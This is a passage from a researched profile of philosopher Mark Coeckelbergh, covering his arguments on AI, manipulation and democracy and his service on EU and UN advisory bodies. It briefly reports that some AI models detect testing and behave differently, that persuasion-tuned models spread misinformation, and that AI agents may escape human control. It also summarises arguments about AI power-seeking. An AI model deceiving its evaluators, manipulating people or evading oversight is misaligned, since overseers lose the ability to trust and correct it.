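Cambridge Analytica fits the first of these well and the others less well. The statistics went to the campaign, not the voters, so the case has little to do with Claire's problem. It does somewhat resemble a bubble, since opponents can hardly answer an advertisement that only one type of voter sees. Claire's case is also less clear than Coeckelbergh suggests. Another reader would see the same statistics and ask about discrimination, and Claire's mistake is a bad inference that people drew long before AI.

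Coeckelbergh also worries that once people know AI can fabricate a convincing video, they may stop trusting their own eyes and rely on whoever owns the detection software to tell them what is real. His example is a 2019 video in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to be drunkenly slurring her words. It is a poor example of AI's power because its maker had only slowed down real footage.

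### Does targeting change minds?

The Cambridge Analytica case shows that a firm tried to manipulate voters, not that it succeeded. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman drew on 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested targeting more directly by having GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write political messages tailored to individual participants. The messages persuaded people, but not detectably more than messages GPT-4 had written without any information about the reader. If that result holds up, cheap, persuasive text for everyone is a greater danger than secret personality profiles.

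Coeckelbergh acknowledges such doubts in the 2022 article. He cites studies that found echo chambers overstated and some evidence of falling polarization, and he says repeatedly that his argument applies only in so far as the effects are real. The title of the 2024 book drops this condition. Asha Pieper, who reviewed the book for the Belgian think tank Beyond the Horizon, finds it short of case studies and data, and it needs them on this point. Part of his argument would hold even if targeting never worked, because people who believe that AI is manipulating everyone will trust each other less. But in that case, exaggerated warnings about manipulation also cause some of the loss of trust.

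He published the 2022 article eight days before the release of ChatGPT, and he has since extended the argument to chatbots. In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (2025) he worries about machines that produce plausible text whether or not it is true. He argues that the best demagogue wins if the public comes to accept such text without caring about its truth.

### His remedies

Coeckelbergh wants schools to teach the limits of statistics and to train students to question their own beliefs. He wants social media companies to redesign their algorithms so that users see opposing views, but he thinks the law will have to force them because bubbles and manipulation are profitable. In a 2024 interview, Rudolphina's *"Why AI Undermines Democracy" by Mark Coeckelbergh*, he also proposed permanent institutions where politicians, technology executives and citizens would meet, with professional mediators to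 help them understand each other. Ahn reports that in the book Coeckelbergh also calls for a stronger press and "democratic AI", meaning systems that developers build from the start to inform citizens and help them deliberate.

These proposals are sensible but vague where they would take power away from someone. Ahn points out that Coeckelbergh discusses public ownership of digital infrastructure and user-owned platforms without endorsing either. Coeckelbergh wants citizens to define the common good and experts to carry it out, but many disputes about AI are over which questions belong to the experts. He also says a handful of companies already decide the future of AI, and it isn't obvious why they would give up anything in talks run by mediators.

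### Artificial Religion (2026)

MIT Press published *Artificial Religion* in April 2026. The book (Coeckelbergh, 2026) expands the chapter on monsters and immortality from *AI Ethics* into a general claim that Western hopes and fears about AI follow a "grammar" inherited from religion. People who have never been to church may use this grammar without noticing. Coeckelbergh connects it to existential needs, which help explain why people think they need such machines at all. He also connects it to the power of the companies that make them, which are harder to regulate when they promise salvation than when they just sell software.

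Robert Geraci, who endorsed the book for its distributor, Penguin Random House, had already made the religious comparison in his own book, *Apocalyptic AI*. Coeckelbergh adds an emphasis on power. Finding a religious pattern in a prediction can explain why people find it gripping, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false. Warnings about climate change follow the same pattern of human pride, a coming disaster and a last chance to repent, and Coeckelbergh takes those warnings very seriously.

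### His view of catastrophic risk

In 2014 the idea that AI might destroy humanity was reaching a wider public. The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014) profiled the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied AI alongside nuclear war and meteor strikes. The institute's director, Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence* the same year. That December Coeckelbergh published "Sure, Artificial Intelligence May End Our World, But That Is Not the Main Problem" in *Wired*. In *AI Ethics* (2020), he treated the worry about superintelligence as largely a distraction.

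He now sounds more alarmed, but about politics. In *Technofascism* (2026), an article in *AI & Society*, Coeckelbergh argues that digital technologies and the way companies and governments run them mirror features of historical fascism. He explained the term that April to the Belgian weekly *Knack*, in Elisa Hulstaert's *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, pointing to surveillance by private companies, targeted propaganda, efforts to turn groups against each other, and the growing ties between political power and big technology firms. He said he uses the word rhetorically, to wake people up, and that the outcome is not inevitable. He also criticised a company with a reputation for ethics, saying that Anthropic had trained its model on copyrighted material from his books without asking him.

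The word "technofascism" may work better as a warning than as a description of what Coeckelbergh has in mind. He told Hulstaert that technofascism needs no open coercion, because it disciplines people through pleasure and convenience. Historical fascists relied on open violence. His description is closer to the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's picture of consumer capitalism, which he cites in the same interview. According to the blog post *Critical AI theory reading group*, several members of a university reading group who discussed the article had a similar reservation and wanted clearer definitions of both fascism and AI.

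Extinction doesn't come up in the *Knack* interview, though Hulstaert didn't ask about it. The University of Vienna's *Publications* page lists a March 2026 piece by Coeckelbergh and Macaulay. According to its title, "agentic AGI", a general AI that acts on its own, will create "a cage for identity". So Coeckelbergh is now willing to discuss general AI as something to prepare for, but the harm in that title is to human identity rather than extinction. He seems to rank the risks much as he did in 2014.

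People who put catastrophe first can answer that his reasons for the ranking have weakened. In 2020 many experts shared his view that general AI was far off, but that view is much harder to hold in 2026. The modern argument also doesn't need a machine that hates its maker, so the age of the story about rebellious creations doesn't count against it. As Motherboard's *Superintelligence and fear mongering* presents the argument, intelligence is the ability to find and use effective means to an end, so greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom adds that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats, and humans could be both a resource and a threat. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". That is true, but developers give AI systems goals, and a system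 with a badly chosen goal could have reason to seek power without any innate desire for it.

The best argument for worrying about human extinction is that it can't be undone. Austria, where Coeckelbergh teaches, lost its democracy in the 1930s and rebuilt it after 1945, but nobody could rebuild anything after extinction, so even a fairly small chance of it deserves much attention. Coeckelbergh could reply that small chances of enormous harms can justify almost any policy, including giving more power to the companies that claim they can prevent such harms. But he also told Hulstaert that a few executives can shape everyone's future without democratic control. If so, they can also risk everyone's survival, which makes the danger look worse.

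## Advising governments, from the European Commission to the United Nations

Coeckelbergh has served on two large official bodies on AI. In 2018 the European Commission appointed him to its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which wrote ethical guidelines for people who build and use AI systems. In 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed him to a scientific panel that assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy. Both bodies published their main documents in the name of the whole group, so those documents are poor evidence of his own views.

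### The Commission's expert group

Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the 52-member AI HLEG. The group included people from Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, as well as academics and representatives of consumer and civil rights organizations. Only a few members were philosophers, among them Coeckelbergh, Luciano Floridi and Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind who represented the European University Association.

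The group published a draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. It then reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, including a new one on society and the environment. It also dropped the principle that AI should do good but kept the one that AI should prevent harm. The draft's section on uses of AI that raise critical concerns included a note that the members hadn't agreed on it.

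The final text of 8 April 2019 defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group did not address legal requirements and derived its own from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It also added a long checklist for developers. The guidelines were not binding, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 cites them in its preamble and turns much of their content into legal duties, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk.

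| Requirement | Meaning | Counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can understand what the system does and step in | Duty for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attacks and fails safely | Duty for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data and check data quality | Duty to check data; older EU law covers privacy |
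| Transparency | People know they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation | Duties for high-risk systems and chatbots |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias and design for all users | Duty to examine data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider effects on society and nature | Mainly voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can get redress | Checks before sale and a right to complain |

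Coeckelbergh announced both versions on his website. He wrote that he was proud to have contributed to "this important work", but he didn't mention which parts he had worked on.

Metzinger was much less pleased. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published that same week, he called the guidelines a case of "ethical white-washing". He and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had spent months on a list of "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI, such as building autonomous weapons or letting the state score its citizens. Other members, many of them from industry, insisted on removing the phrase, and the final text lists such uses only as examples of critical concerns. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with passages that the group didn't use, was also disappointed and agreed that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time. Two years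 later, in the Forschung & Lehre interview *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), Metzinger still blamed mainly the business representatives for stopping more serious ethical approaches early on.

### The white paper

By April 2020 Coeckelbergh had become a critic too. The Commission had published a white paper that February setting out its plans for regulating AI, and he and Metzinger reviewed it in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, under the title *Warum das EU-Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz enttäuscht* ("Why the EU white paper on artificial intelligence disappoints"). They begin by praising its link to climate policy and its mention of risks to mental health. They think its best proposal is to check AI systems before anyone can sell them in Europe, because this pushes developers to consider ethics while they are still designing them.

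Their main objection is that the Commission wanted these checks only in high-risk sectors. An AI application can easily move from one sector to another, and its risks change over time, so they feared that applications without a high-risk label would enter Europe unexamined. They also complain that the Commission ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics and left out autonomous weapons. They ask whether the arms industry intervened, but their only evidence is the omission, which is more simply explained by the fact that defense is largely a matter for the member states.

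Metzinger and Coeckelbergh were angriest about how the Commission had treated its own experts. It hadn't waited for the group's final results, and members had to read about the white paper in the press. They conclude that the few ethicists in the group "have been nothing but a fig leaf". This doesn't fit well with Metzinger's complaint the year before that industry had stripped the guidelines of serious ethics. If that was true, the Commission lost less by ignoring the group. But the article is a much better guide to Coeckelbergh's opinions than the guidelines are, since only two people signed it.

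The AI Act addressed some of their criticisms. It lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or grading students, so a system's status no longer depends only on its sector. It requires checks before sale, though companies do the checks themselves for most high-risk uses. The Act also bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines. This counts against the idea that the ethical debate served only to delay regulation, although the law took another five years. The Act excludes military uses, so it does not address the two philosophers' concerns about weapons.

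### A death in Belgium and an open letter

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties, a father of two, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, his widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Her testimony can't show what caused his death, but it led Coeckelbergh and other academics to sign an open letter in *La Libre*, "We are not ready for manipulative AI".

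The signatories argued that people react emotionally to a realistic conversation even when they don't want to, and form a bond that others can exploit. A label telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore not enough. Daniela Tafani (2023), discussing the letter on an Italian mailing list, pointed to Replika, a companion chatbot that had carried such a label. It also had topics users could unlock only by logging in several times in one day.

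The AI Act was still a draft at the time. The signatories objected that it didn't class chatbots as high-risk and that it banned manipulation only when it led to physical or mental harm, which is hard to prove. Until the law was ready, they wanted the authorities to use data protection and consumer law and, if necessary, impose "targeted moratoria". They didn't ask for a general halt to AI development. The final Act extended the ban to other kinds of significant harm, but for most chatbots the main duty is still to tell users that they are dealing with a machine.

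The letter marks a change of emphasis for Coeckelbergh. In his work on robots, he had defended people who treat a robot seal as a companion. In the letter, he and others warned that the same readiness to respond makes people vulnerable. The two positions are compatible, since a response can be natural and still be dangerous when a company profits from it, but he wrote less about the company's role in his earlier work.

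Coeckelbergh also lists national posts on the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, the Belgian Federal Advisory Committee on Data and Artificial Intelligence, and the expert council of the Austrian UNESCO Commission, a national body that is not part of UNESCO.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed them, including Coeckelbergh, for a term that runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Coeckelbergh doesn't represent Belgium, although the panel lists him under that country. He is the only member whom the panel's *Panel Members* list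 describes as a philosopher. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

According to its *FAQ*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI each year and presents a report to governments at a UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular topics. Its work should be relevant to policy, but it can't set rules or tell governments what to do. Military AI is outside its remit, so as a member Coeckelbergh is again advising an institution that has left out the subject he and Metzinger found missing from the white paper.

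### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and three days together in Madrid. The report warns mainly that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Methods for testing and overseeing such systems have improved much more slowly. Some models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good test result may be a poor guide to how they will act later. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

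The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes three dangers for information and democracy. "Epistemic erosion" is a gradual loss of people's shared ability to tell truth from falsehood. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a dishonest person gains from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, because fakes exist. "Synthetic consensus" is machine-made content that makes an opinion look far more popular than it is.

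The panel's experimental evidence is mostly about persuasion. Extra training raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better prompts raised it by up to 27 percent. Between 15 and 40 percent of the claims made by models tuned to persuade were probably misinformation, yet the false claims persuaded people as well as the true ones. In one laboratory study, such a model moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Although the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, its conclusion is fairly prescriptive: governments should regulate how companies target and amplify content, rather than judging individual posts.

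The panel's evidence about real elections is weaker. Its overview refers to documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes, but in its case studies the panel is more careful and acknowledges that experts disagree about the role of AI. In the most dramatic case, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election. One of the contested factors there was what a social media platform had chosen to promote, and the legal dispute continues. The laboratory results show how a persuasive AI system can affect someone who talks to it, but not that one has decided an election.

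In September the panel followed the report with a brief on AI agents. It found no assurance that humans can reliably keep such agents under control (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

### What Coeckelbergh has said about the panel

The report's chapter on democracy resembles Coeckelbergh's argument about epistemic agency, but that isn't enough to credit him with it. All 40 members put their names to the report, and others had worked on the same problems. Ressa, for example, had spent years exposing disinformation in the Philippines.

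Coeckelbergh told the UN's regional information centre, in UNRIC's *Belgian philosopher*, that the panel's emphasis would be "less on governance and more on giving scientific expertise", and that he would report on the expertise in AI ethics. He personally favors global governance of AI. He thinks binding rules are unlikely any time soon, but that it is important to prepare for them.

In the same interview, he said that the risk is "not so much about AI becoming conscious or taking over". He was more worried about politics, addiction and people who are lonely or mentally ill. The panel takes loss of control much more seriously. Its members declare only broad agreement with the report and needn't endorse every point, so his membership doesn't show that he has changed his mind. The interview isn't evidence of dissent either, since he gave it as a new member and wasn't commenting on the report.

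### Does the definition hide the people who build AI?

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The drafters of the EU's AI Act also left it out, but they described the system as "designed" by someone to operate with some autonomy. The panel writes that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and that they learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio complains that this definition mentions no designer, and he blames Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks draws attention to the machine and away from its makers.

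The panel's wording is partly defensible. "Experience" has been a technical term in machine learning for decades, and a system can pick up objectives that no one wrote down, which is a reason to drop "human-defined". Salvaggio himself quotes a passage where the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. His explanation is also doubtful, because someone who fears losing control of AI has a strong reason to name the companies that could prevent it. Still, lawmakers tend to copy definitions without the chapters that follow, and the panel could easily have added a few words about developers to its definition.

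Coeckelbergh's view of language gives Salvaggio some support, because it implies that calling data "experience" isn't harmless. But the definition is the panel's, so it doesn't show which wording Coeckelbergh would have preferred.

### How independent is the panel?

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* how anyone outside the panel could check its independence. Virginia Dignum had served on the AI HLEG with Coeckelbergh and on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The paper notes that the panel discloses its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. It also asks why the panel gave so much space to catastrophic risk and so little to the everyday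 harms of existing systems, and how the panel settled disagreements. It stresses that none of this is evidence of improper influence.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. He adds that governments didn't want the UN's digital technology office to run the panel's secretariat, but that office now coordinates it.

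The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already answered some of this in its FAQ. According to the FAQ, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. The lack of an approval step is an advantage over the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. But members disclose their interests only within the organization, so readers can't see what they declared.

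The question became more pressing in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties strengthen the case for publishing every member's declaration, which would also protect members who have nothing to declare. The ties don't make the panel's findings false, and its September brief was critical of OpenAI.
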